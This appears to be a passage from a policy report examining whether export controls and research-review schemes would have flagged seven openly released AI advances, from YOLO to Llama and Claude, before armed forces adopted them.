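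For Vasankari's sonar study, the Finnish Navy supplied 1,299 images of mines, mine-like objects, rocks and wrecks on the floor of the Baltic Sea. He and his colleagues fine-tuned several freely available image recognition networks and combined their outputs. When mines and mine-like objects were counted as one class, the best combination was right 73% of the time, which he judged too unreliable for operational use. The images had also lost resolution in earlier processing. Maven's first training sets had more than 100 times as many labelled images, because the Pentagon paid people to label them.

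Reinforcement learning has a related problem, since it needs a simulator instead of a collection of examples. Vasankari and colleagues reviewed work published since 2000 that involved researchers from a group of NATO countries, and found 20 programs that used reinforcement learning to support military decisions. None was in service, and nearly all the teams had built their own simulators. The AlphaDogfight teams could train on a flight simulator that was available for free. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had listed an accurate simulation, quick signs of progress and plentiful human examples among the features of tasks that suit AI. Dogfighting had the first two features, which a naval campaign lacks.

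Vasankari's visit to Ukraine complicates his argument a little. Every company he met that was developing automatic tracking and attack used YOLO or something similar, adapted to targets such as enemy drones. Yet only a few said they concentrated on collecting data from the front. He saw no use of generative AI. Ten days of meetings are a small sample, and the companies may have kept quiet about their data. But if they had little data from the front, they were relying largely on YOLO's training on civilian pictures.

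This suggests that the amount of military data matters less when the military's material resembles civilian material. A truck filmed by a drone resembles a truck in a holiday photograph, and an army's travel forms resemble a company's, but hardly anyone publishes sonar images of sea mines. Money can also make up for a shortage of data, as it did for Maven, and Vasankari accepts that large countries with their own AI companies face fewer of these limits than small ones such as Finland.

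## Whether export controls would have flagged these advances

Governments can already act on forecasts of military use through export-control laws, which require a licence before certain goods, software and technical knowledge leave the country. But none of the seven advances seems to have needed a licence when its makers released it. Three (Google's toolkit, soft actor-critic and Claude) went mainly to the American military or its contractors, so they didn't have to cross a border.

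### How a control list works

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security maintains the main list of dual-use items. Each entry has a code, such as 4E091, where "4" stands for computers and "E" for technology, meaning technical knowledge. Software entries have a "D" instead. An exporter looks for an entry that matches the item and then checks whether that entry requires a licence for the destination. Items that the Export Administration Regulations cover but the list doesn't are called EAR99 and usually need no licence.

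Many entries describe an item by measurable parameters. Entry 3A090.a covers chips with a "total processing performance" of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if the chip also packs enough of that performance into a small area. Roughly,

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. It therefore scores about 15,800, more than three times the higher threshold.

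Other entries cover items "specially designed" for a purpose, which is a stricter test than being useful for it. The American definition excludes software that its makers developed for general use, with no particular type of product in mind. An object detector that can find zebras or tanks fits that exclusion well.

Published work is largely exempt from export controls. Section 734.7 of the American regulations excludes software or technology that has been made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on an open website is enough, as is submitting an algorithm or dataset to a journal that will publish it. Section 734.8 exempts fundamental research, meaning work whose results researchers ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep secret.

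The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on common control lists, similarly exempts technology "in the public domain" and "basic scientific research". The European Union copies the Wassenaar list, including these exemptions, into an annex of its dual-use regulation, 2021/821.

The EU and the United States also have rules based on the buyer. Under Article 4 of the EU regulation, an exporter needs a licence even for an unlisted item if the authorities warn that it may be for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Article 5 applies the same rule to surveillance technology that may be used for repression. The United States has an Entity List of buyers who can't receive even EAR99 items without a licence, and China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) has been on it since 2015. But published software isn't subject to the American regulations, so even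 buyers on the list can download it without a licence.

### The list of 2018

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the Commerce Department to control "emerging and foundational technologies" that matter to national security. That November, the department published a list of candidate technologies and, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2018), gave the public 30 days to comment.

The list had 14 categories. The AI category listed whole fields of research, including computer vision, speech recognition, natural language processing and reinforcement learning. A separate surveillance category included "faceprint and voiceprint technologies". Crowell & Moring's *Identifying and Defining Emerging Technologies Subject to Control for Export* (2018) notes that the categories largely matched those in a report on China by DIUx, the Pentagon office that later released the xView satellite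 images.

None of this was binding. The technologies were then under low-level controls such as EAR99, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Commerce Department Requests Public Comments for Emerging Technologies’ Export Controls*, and the department was asking whether they needed stricter ones. It also said it was not trying to extend the rules to fundamental research. The broadest of the three lists would therefore have left the exemption for academic papers in place.

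### The geospatial software control of 2020

The first AI control to come out of this process was very narrow. From January 6, 2020, exporters needed a licence to send certain software for analysing geospatial imagery, such as satellite and aerial photographs, anywhere except Canada. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) gives the definition. The software had to be specially designed to train a deep neural network for this task, and it also had to do all four of these things:

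1. provide a graphical interface in which the user picks out examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house, and of things that aren't that object;
2. adjust the examples to a standard scale, colour and rotation;
3. train the network on them;
4. find further objects in the imagery by matching their rotation with that of the examples.

Google's detection toolkit meets only the third condition. It trains detectors, but Google didn't design it for overhead images, and users need another program to label their images. YOLO fails for the same reasons. An analyst could combine either with a free labelling program to do much the same job without using any controlled software.

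The custom product that Google's engineers built for Project Maven came closer to meeting the control's criteria, since they trained it on wide-area aerial images and gave it an interface. It isn't publicly known whether it adjusted images for rotation. In any case, the control came two years after Maven's first deployment and exempted certain exports by or to US government agencies.

The control was also temporary. The Bureau had put the software in a holding category that lasts one year and can be extended twice, by a year each time, while the government seeks agreement from other countries. The United States submitted a proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but the members did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time to consider the proposal in 2021, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement*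 (2022). Agreement might have been hard to reach anyway, because Wassenaar decides by consensus and Russia is a member.

The second extension ran out on January 6, 2023. Extending the control further required a formal finding by a senior official and a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, a copy of the regulation checked in June 2026, still has the 2023 expiry date and lists no later amendment. The software has therefore almost certainly become EAR99. Its continued presence in the table is weak evidence that it is still controlled, since the table also includes an epoxy whose control was due to end in 2016.

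### The control on model weights of 2025

In its last week, the Biden administration instead set a threshold based on computation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created entry 4E091 for the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. These would have been the first export controls on AI model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. Companies based in the United States or 18 friendly countries and territories could have moved such weights fairly freely if they met security conditions. Officials would have started from a presumption of refusal for most other recipients.

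The exemptions were broad:

- **Published weights.** The rule didn't cover them at any size.
- **Light fine-tuning of published weights.** Further training was free up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or a quarter of the amount needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher.
- **Weaker closed models.** Weights were exempt if the model was less capable than the best published one.
- **Hosted access.** Using a model through an app or an API remained unrestricted, because only the weights counted as the controlled item.

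The Bureau exempted weaker closed models because it expected nobody to steal their weights when a better model was available for free, and it exempted open-weight models because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks "for now". But the exemption for closed models meant that anyone in the world, including a company in China, could narrow the control by publishing a stronger open-weight model. Closed models up to that level would then have been exempt.

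The model behind ChatBIT was nowhere near the threshold. Meta trained Llama's 13-billion-parameter version for 135,000 processor-hours on Nvidia's A100 chips, which perform at most 312 trillion operations a second. That gives an upper limit of

135,000 × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.5 × 10²³ operations,

or less than a six-hundredth of 10²⁶.

Nobody ever needed a licence under the weights control. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply, but on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. A year later, a decision by Congress's auditors, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), found that the rule was still legally in effect and that the announcement was also a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that the department withdrew a draft rule on chip exports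 in March 2026 without giving a reason. The department repealed the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal removed entry 4E091.

| Measure | What it covered | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 list | Most of AI, by field of research | Never binding |
| January 2020 control | Geospatial training software that met four conditions | Almost certainly lapsed in January 2023 |
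| January 2025 control | Unpublished weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations | Unenforced from May 2025, repealed in November 2026 |

### The seven cases under the rules of their day

The next table shows whether the 2018 list, applied retroactively where necessary, would have named each advance, and whether the American rules in force at the time required a licence for its release. The answers are interpretations of the rules, since no court or agency seems to have ruled on any of the cases.

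| Advance and release | Named by the 2018 list? | Licence needed at release? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Object Detection API, 2017 | Yes, as computer vision | No | Google published it, and no entry covered general object detectors |
| YOLO, 2015 | Yes, as computer vision | No | Paper and code were public |
| Face and person datasets, 2015–17 | Partly: the list named faceprint technology, but not photographs | No | Most were on open websites, and no entry covered such images |
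| Whisper, 2022 | Yes, as speech recognition | No | OpenAI published the weights, and the geospatial control was irrelevant |
| Soft actor-critic, 2018 | Yes, as reinforcement learning | No | Published university research |
| Llama, first version, 2023 | Yes, as natural language processing | Probably not | No entry covered model weights, but Meta restricted access |
| Claude, 2023 | Yes, as natural language processing | No | No entry covered it, and the military user was American |

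Llama is the least certain case because Meta initially restricted access and use, so the weights may not have counted as "published". If they did not, they were EAR99, and Meta would have needed a licence to send them to a buyer on the Entity List. The licence requirement would have mattered only if a listed institute had applied under its own name, and unauthorised copies were soon available anyway. The same argument applies to face datasets that researchers had to request, such as MegaFace.

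Microsoft's sales to the Israeli army crossed a border, but they were mostly sales of a service. Under the later control on model weights, exports of the most advanced closed weights to Israel would have faced a presumption of refusal, because Israel was not among the 18 favoured places. The army could still have used the same models through Microsoft's cloud.

The 2018 list named six of the seven advances outright and part of the seventh, but the binding rules applied to none of them. This fits the expectation that broad lists name nearly everything while binding rules cover almost nothing that is openly published. The seven cases are a small, hand-picked sample, but the reasons for these results would apply to almost any open release.

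The list covered most of the field, so the fact that it included all seven advances is weak evidence that it could identify those with military uses. If it included every advance that armed forces go on to use and 95% of the rest, finding an advance on it would raise a 1% chance of military use to only about 1.05%. A reviewer would still have to examine nearly the whole field to find the few advances that armed forces go on to use.

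Adding object detectors or speech recognisers to the binding list wouldn't have changed the verdicts for published work either, because the exemption takes precedence over the list. A government would have to narrow the exemption. The United States did this for encryption, and in the 1990s people needed a licence to post strong encryption code online. It had relaxed most of those rules by 2000, after programmers challenged them in court as restrictions on speech. Restricting model weights could lead to similar challenges. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections regardless.

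### Telling military uses from civilian ones

Lists of "critical" technologies have long been too broad. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) reviewed four decades of US government lists and found that they named almost every modern innovation that could help preserve American superiority. They also cite a 2021 finding by Congress's auditors that such lists tended to be too broad to guide protection.

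Their own question is why states manage to limit some weapons by agreement and not others. They classify technologies by distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and integration, which is how widely a technology has spread through both the armed forces and the civilian economy. Agreements are least likely when distinguishability is low and integration is high, because inspectors then have to look very closely to tell the uses apart, and inspecting a technology used throughout the armed forces that closely can expose military secrets.

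After the First World War, the Allies told inspectors of German industry to separate general machinery from machinery "especially intended" for making weapons, such as lathes for gun barrels. The inspectors had about 7,000 factories to check, and many of the machines could make either weapons or civilian goods. The export-control term "specially designed" poses a similar problem for software. Someone reading YOLO's code in 2015 could not have told whether a user meant to detect buses or armoured vehicles.

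Vaynman and Volpe didn't classify AI, because they studied complete weapons and vehicles. In a quick check of technologies they had left out, they rated computer chips and high-performance computers low on distinguishability and high on integration. They warned against drawing strong conclusions from such cases, since states gain little from limiting these technologies and may never have wanted to. Their theory is about treaties, whereas a government can impose export controls without an agreement.

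*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applies the two measures to large general-purpose models. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, finds that these models are highly integrated and that their civilian and military uses are fairly hard to tell apart, though this varies with the stage of development. Data and algorithms reveal very little about a developer's purpose. Computing power is the most promising input to monitor. Deployment can reveal more, especially if the military has to adapt a model and connect it to its own hardware.

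NUDT's researchers downloaded the same face photographs as everyone else. Maven's labelled drone video and PHANG-MAN's months of simulated dogfights had an obvious military purpose, but by then the military or its contractors were doing the work, and they had no reason to ask their own country's export office for permission.

### Controls on chips and finished systems

If software is hard to control, a government can concentrate on hardware instead. Chips are physical objects made by a small number of manufacturers, and developers need thousands of them to train the largest models. Model weights, by contrast, can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantly, as the Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out in 2025. The argument for chip controls depends on being able to count chips, not on telling their uses apart, which Vaynman and Volpe rate as difficult.

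Of the seven cases, the one that export controls would have come closest to flagging also involves chips. A Chinese army laboratory requested H100s, which need an American licence to be exported to China, but the models it wanted to run on them were free to download.

Until recently a Chinese company could avoid the restriction by renting chips in another country. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security rule that repealed the weights control, now requires a licence to supply chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. The Bureau's reasons include the use of advanced models to develop weapons and coordinate cyber-espionage. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, and the Bureau counts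 linked data centres together so that operators can't avoid it by splitting the work between them.

That threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s (12,000,000 / 15,800). At full speed, these chips would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the rule is a serious obstacle to training a leading model. But they could repeat the training of the Llama model behind ChatBIT in under three days, if they ran as efficiently as Meta's did. Fine-tuning it would take minutes. Controls at this level can slow a rival's most advanced work without affecting most of the military uses documented so far.

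The gap is even larger for small chips. By Nvidia's published speeds, even the most powerful Jetson Orin module scores about 1,100, below the lower threshold of 1,600. The modules in Russian drones got there despite separate sanctions. The Bureau reported in 2025 that Chinese companies had also bought larger, controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries, and in November 2026 it added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion.

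The controls mostly burden civilian users, since they buy most of the chips. The new rule spares some of these users by exempting computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops. But the exemption brings back the problem of telling uses apart. Someone has to check how chips are used, because a chip that runs a recommendation system can later train another model. When the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, it called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and argued that it would damage American industry. Strict controls also give other countries a reason to buy chips elsewhere or develop their own, which would eventually weaken the controls.

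Governments can also wait to apply export controls until someone builds a finished military system. Hickey suggests limits on specific weapon platforms as one way to reduce the danger of misreading a rival's AI. A drone with a warhead and a detector trained on armoured vehicles is far easier to classify than the detector alone, and most countries already license arms exports. This approach doesn't restrict people who use machine learning to count zebras or transcribe meetings.

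Arms-export rules apply to sales, and most of the military users in the seven cases built their own systems or bought them at home. Russia assembled the V2U, Chinese researchers made ChatBIT, and the Pentagon's contractors built Maven. NATO's acquisition of its version of Maven in 2025 might have required an export licence, but that was eight years after Google released its toolkit, and the American military had already used Maven in several wars.

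## Whether research and publication review would have flagged them

Export law barely restricts published research, but a funding agency, university or conference can raise concerns before publication. US agencies have had rules for reviewing risky biology research since 2012, and AI conferences began asking authors about possible harms in 2020. Most of the seven advances would have passed a test as narrow as the one for biology, but the broadest question proposed for AI research would have flagged all of them.

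### The test from the life sciences

According to ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, the 2012 policy covered biology research that scientists could reasonably expect to yield something that could be "directly misapplied to pose a significant threat". A United States Government (2024) policy made "directly" more precise by requiring that the harm be possible "with no, or only minor, modification". Without such a limit, the rules would cover most of biology, since almost any finding about germs could eventually help a weapons maker.

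The standard example is an experiment that made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals. The altered virus was dangerous as soon as it existed, and anyone with the published method and a laboratory could try to recreate it. Even so, the limits on publishing the work lasted only a few months and ended once the scientists had revised their article, as Grinbaum and Adomaitis recount. A freeze on federal funding lasted until 2017.

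The current US policy on high-risk life sciences research is dated July 20, 2026, and was released eight days later, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It replaces earlier policies and bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful in one of seven ways, such as spreading more easily or evading detection. Experts must expect the dangerous outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", so a remote possibility isn't enough. An independent body must review proposals that might qualify. Researchers assess in writing whether their own proposals might do so, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of those who answer no.

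None of the seven advances involves a biological agent, so none would need review under this policy. ASPR's text also does not cover purely computational biology unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part. That exception depends on who is doing the research, which is much easier to check than how the research might be used. A similar rule for AI could have flagged Microsoft's joint papers with China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) if it had applied to privately funded work, but it wouldn't have stopped NUDT from downloading Microsoft's photographs.

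### Adapting the test to language models

Grinbaum and Adomaitis propose applying the biologists' approach to language models. They reject the widest definition of dual use, which covers anything people could use for good or ill, because it would include kitchen knives, and suggest requiring a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. They then look for a language-model counterpart to each of seven types of experiment that US biosecurity advisers listed in 2007. For instance, they match an experiment that lets a germ infect new hosts with a fall in cost that lets more people misuse a model.

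Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that research on language models as a whole belongs in the category. This gives up the main advantage of the biological test, which picked out a few experiments from a large field. A reviewer who puts all language models in the category still doesn't know whether Llama needs more attention than the others. They also set aside the civil-military meaning of dual use, so they weren't trying to predict which models an army would adopt.

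Grinbaum and Adomaitis's practical recommendations include testing models for abuse, publishing the results, and marking machine-written text so that software can recognise it. These would have made little difference to ChatBIT, because its developers already knew that language models invent facts, and an army doesn't need a watermark to recognise its own chatbot's output. Grinbaum and Adomaitis also acknowledge an enforcement problem, since US biology rules work mainly through government grants, which the big AI developers don't depend on.

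### What authors wrote when a conference asked

In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. Technical reviewers could also refer a paper to ethics specialists. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and found that the statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences.

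In about 10% of the papers, authors effectively opted out of the requirement, for example by stating that it was "not applicable". This happened in 25% of theory papers and 2% of applications papers. NeurIPS had allowed it for work too general to bring any particular application to mind, which excused the kind of research that is hardest to keep out of military use. The soft actor-critic paper, which describes a general method for training agents, could probably have used the same exemption.

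Authors who did write a statement seldom seem to have considered military use. Ashurst and colleagues list the most frequent words for areas of application, from "medical" (238 uses) down to "industry" (73). The list includes "surveillance" (79) but not "military", which therefore probably appeared fewer than 73 times in 1,898 statements, though some authors may have written "weapons" or "defence" instead. Ashurst and colleagues also cite a survey in which just under half of authors had spent less than an hour on their statement.

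A few papers addressed possible harms much more seriously. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, included a 4,337-word statement on misuse, bias and energy use, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis.

The separate statement lasted one year. NeurIPS (2021) replaced it with a checklist and let authors discuss harms wherever they liked, but within the page limit. In the present checklist, NeurIPS asks authors to point out any "direct path" to a negative application, wording close to the biologists'. This request is easy to satisfy. The answer in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), a paper on an unrelated subject, only describes the study and mentions no benefit or harm.

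The NeurIPS code of ethics goes further by ruling out research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems". None of the seven advances had that goal. The code also asks authors to consider foreseeable misuse that could injure or kill people, and to report the consequences they know of or expect. If a model has a high risk of misuse, they should release it with safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept. An ethics flag usually leads to a second review, but NeurIPS (2026) explains in its call for ethics reviewers that the main reviews alone decide whether to accept a paper.

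### Asking language researchers about military use

For *Thorny Roses*, Lucie-Aimée Kaffee and colleagues surveyed people who work on language processing. In spring 2022, 256 people took part, but only 48 completed the form. Of those, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. When asked about preventing misuse, 31.8% said they did nothing, which was the most common answer. Another 22.7% tried to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse. People who worry about misuse were probably more likely to finish the survey, so the field as a whole may pay less attention to it than these figures suggest.

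Kaffee and colleagues then wrote a checklist of eight questions for authors. The third is "Can any scientific artefacts you create be used for military application?" The answer is nearly always yes, since armies also translate documents and correct spelling. The question also fits poorly with the paper's own definition, which covers only malicious reuse and excludes "sanction", meaning violence that those in power regard as justified. A government would usually put its own army's work in that category. The checklist's creators present it as a way to start a discussion, and it makes more sense for that than for screening research.

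Researchers don't always take precautions against dangers they recognise, even obvious ones. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), a study of papers on AI agents that attack computer systems, found that 57% acknowledged dual use but only 15% reported countermeasures.

### A strict test and a loose test

The strict test, adapted from the biologists' standard, flags work if experts, given what they knew at its release, could reasonably expect someone to use it with little or no modification to cause a specific and serious harm. The loose test, which extends Kaffee and colleagues' third question to intelligence agencies, flags work if any military use is plausible.

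The table applies both tests to the seven cases. The verdicts are judgements, and another reviewer could reasonably change some of them.

| Advance | Strict test | Loose test | What decides the strict verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Object Detection API | No | Yes | Users had to label their own aerial images and train a detector on them |
| YOLO | No | Yes | It recognised 20 everyday kinds of object, and a weapon would need new training and an aircraft |
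| Face and person datasets | Borderline | Yes | Duke's video was ready to train a surveillance tracker, but someone still had to build one |
| Whisper | Borderline | Yes | It could transcribe phone calls as released, but the user needed access to other people's calls |
| Soft actor-critic | No | Yes | It was a training method, and users had to supply a simulator and a reward |
| Llama, first version | No | Yes | Fine-tuning was cheap, but a general text generator pointed to no particular military harm |
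| Claude | No | Yes | Anthropic kept the weights and could turn customers away |

The loose test flags every case, so it can't distinguish between them. Whether the strict test flags a case depends mostly on how much work remains between the release and the harm. Whisper was a finished program for a definite task, and OpenAI itself had warned about surveillance. By contrast, soft actor-critic was an equation and a procedure, and Lockheed Martin's team needed months of training and advice from military officers to turn it into a dogfighting agent. The source of funding doesn't change the result, although the Navy's support for YOLO was a good reason to expect military interest.

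The strict test matches later military use poorly. It clears YOLO, which reportedly guides a Russian attack drone, and Claude, which US forces reportedly used in a system that picks targets. Whisper comes closest to being flagged, but nobody has confirmed that any army has used it. Most of the danger in these cases came from what the military added, such as labelled video, explosives or a list of suspects, whereas in biology the virus itself may be the danger.

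How a reviewer would have judged Llama depends on which harm they had in mind. Someone worried about cheap propaganda or fraud, as Grinbaum and Adomaitis are, might call it borderline. The Duke video is similar, since the clearest harm was to the privacy of the students in it. The university's ethics board had approved the project, but such boards mainly protect the people being studied and seldom consider who might use the results. Conferences now pay more attention to biometric data. ICML, for example, tells reviewers to flag systems that collect it in "real time" in public places for law enforcement. Read literally, that rule wouldn't cover a video of students that researchers recorded for a tracking benchmark.

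A later review would have had more information. When Anthropic wrote exceptions into its contracts for intelligence agencies in June 2024, it knew the customer and the kind of use. The biology policy of 2026 requires researchers to keep reassessing their work as it develops. The equivalent for a hosted model would be to review each new contract, but that is a company's decision about its customers and has nothing to do with publishing papers.

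### How many flags would be false alarms?

Most real screens would be somewhere between the two tests. Suppose that a conference publishes 1,000 papers and armed forces later adopt 50 of them. A screen catches 80% of those 50 and wrongly flags 20% of the rest:

correct flags = 0.8 × 50 = 40

false alarms = 0.2 × 950 = 190

share of flags that are correct = 40 / (40 + 190) ≈ 17%

In a hypothetical example with invented inputs, a review screen flags 230 papers, including 190 that armed forces never use, and misses 10 that they do use. Nobody knows what share of papers armed forces actually adopt, and nobody has measured how well reviewers can predict adoption.

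The result depends heavily on how often the screen wrongly flags a paper. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the unadopted papers instead of 20%, there would be about 48 false alarms, and almost half of the flags would be correct. But reviewers would have to clear 19 out of every 20 papers that no army will adopt, even though most of these would have some plausible military use. The loose test would flag nearly all 1,000 papers, and about 5% of those flags would be correct, which is no better than choosing at random.

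Even a correct flag means only that an army later used the work, perhaps for routine paperwork. The number of flags would also be hard to handle. If reviewers flagged 23% of papers, as in the first example, the papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2020 would have produced about 440 flags, 190 of them false alarms. Whether that is tolerable depends on what a flag requires. Each false alarm would take an afternoon if authors had to add a paragraph, but if they had to withhold their code, 190 groups and their readers would lose much of the value of publishing.

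### What a flag could have changed

A few months' delay would have achieved little in most of these cases. Primer was already transcribing and translating intercepted Russian radio six months before Whisper came out. Delay is most useful when someone can use the time to prepare a defence. Researchers who find a security flaw, for instance, often tell the software's maker first so it can fix the flaw, but nobody can issue a fix that protects people from object detectors.

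Staged release, in which the developer gives access to selected users first, has a mixed record. Meta tried it with the first Llama, and unauthorised copies spread anyway. It might have worked better for MegaFace, because the University of Washington kept records of who asked for the photographs. The university could have refused police and military applicants, although they could have asked a friend at another university to get the photographs for them. A determined army would still have got the images, but a laboratory that only wanted a convenient benchmark might have chosen a different one.

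Licence terms did even less. Meta banned military use, and the ChatBIT team ignored the ban. Duke and Microsoft prohibited commercial use of their datasets, but that didn't cover use by an army. A reviewer could have pointed out that gap, but closing it would have deterred only users who respect licences or fear being sued. Contract terms are more effective for hosted models, because the supplier may be able to cut off the service.

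Flagging soft actor-critic would probably have made no difference unless the paper had been suppressed, because readers who understand the method can write their own version. Redmon's withdrawal from computer vision research showed how little an author can do once others have the code.

A flag after publication can still have some effect. NeurIPS tells authors not to use datasets that their creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise them. The rule applies only to people who want to publish there, who may include researchers at military universities. It can't affect what an army does with the same data in private.

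### Who should review, and what?

The case against reviewing general methods is strong. In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee and colleagues summarise a 2009 paper by Gary Marchant and Lynda Pope, who argued that nobody can enforce a ban on a line of research across borders or predict which advances will have harmful applications. Marchant and Pope preferred laws against misuse, but those laws do little against a government that considers its own use legitimate.

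Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, draws the opposite conclusion from the difficulty of governing AI and argues for precautions early in the research process. Early review has one clear advantage, since nobody can recall a dataset or a set of weights after release. But reviewers know least about the uses at that stage. This trade-off is worst for a method like soft actor-critic. It is much less severe for a collection of faces, because the uses are fairly obvious and the makers can still choose not to publish it. Reviewers can also test what a finished model does before its release. Review effort therefore seems better spent on datasets and models than on methods.

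*Addressing the risks of dual use research* (2025) argues that scientists are prone to mistakes when they weigh the risks and benefits of their own work, and recommends sharing the review with people who can judge more impartially. Someone who followed defence policy in June 2017 could have told Google's researchers that the Pentagon had just asked for software to detect objects in drone video. But the people who know most about military needs often work for the military. A Pentagon official would have had little reason to object to Google's toolkit, and an official who objected because of a secret use couldn't have explained why.

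Review also has drawbacks for open science. Grinbaum and Adomaitis warn that less established research groups could struggle to comply. They also say the biology guidelines asked scientists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible", an instruction hardly anyone could follow. Under the 2026 policy, an institution whose research might produce a dangerous agent needs a review body of at least five experts. Google could easily set up a similar body for AI, but a small university department would find it much harder.

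In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) consider the gap between civilian and military AI "unusually small" and fear that governments will therefore go too far in restricting publications and researchers' travel. They would rather regulate finished military systems that need machine learning to work and that help to select targets or advise on the use of force. None of the seven advances met that description when it was released. The rule still takes judgement to apply, since their examples include ChatBIT, whose developers described an intelligence chatbot and mentioned command decisions only as a future possibility.

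In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) look for remedies outside review. They urge researchers to refuse military funding where they can and to organise with colleagues, as Google's employees did over Project Maven. Refusing military money would have affected YOLO and the Duke dataset, but not the advances that companies paid for themselves. Refusing to work for an army has more force, because the army can't get engineers' labour by downloading it. It also avoids the false-alarm problem, since the engineers already know who the customer is.

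### Should researchers publish their failures?

In April 2026, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia presented their paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, in a workshop on military uses of AI research where Redmon was an invited speaker. The AI for Peace workshop's organisers (2025) wrote that the main conferences had no formal place for researchers to discuss the weaponisation of their work.

Another 2026 ICLR workshop paper, *When Failures Travel*, extends the worry to negative results. It argues that reporting failed models, abandoned datasets and known limitations can unintentionally make military reuse easier. This is plausible. For example, Google's researchers reported that their fastest detectors were very poor at finding small objects, which could have saved weeks of testing for anyone choosing a detector for aerial video. The paper calls its analysis preliminary, and the effect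 would be hard to measure because engineers rarely record the mistakes that someone else's paper helped them avoid.

Withholding such results could easily do more harm than good. For instance, the warning that Whisper can invent text protects patients and defendants when hospitals and courts use the software, as well as people whose calls an army intercepts. Screening would also work poorly on failure reports. The strict test would pass nearly all of them because they contain nothing that someone could directly misapply, and the loose test would flag almost every paper with an honest section on its limitations.
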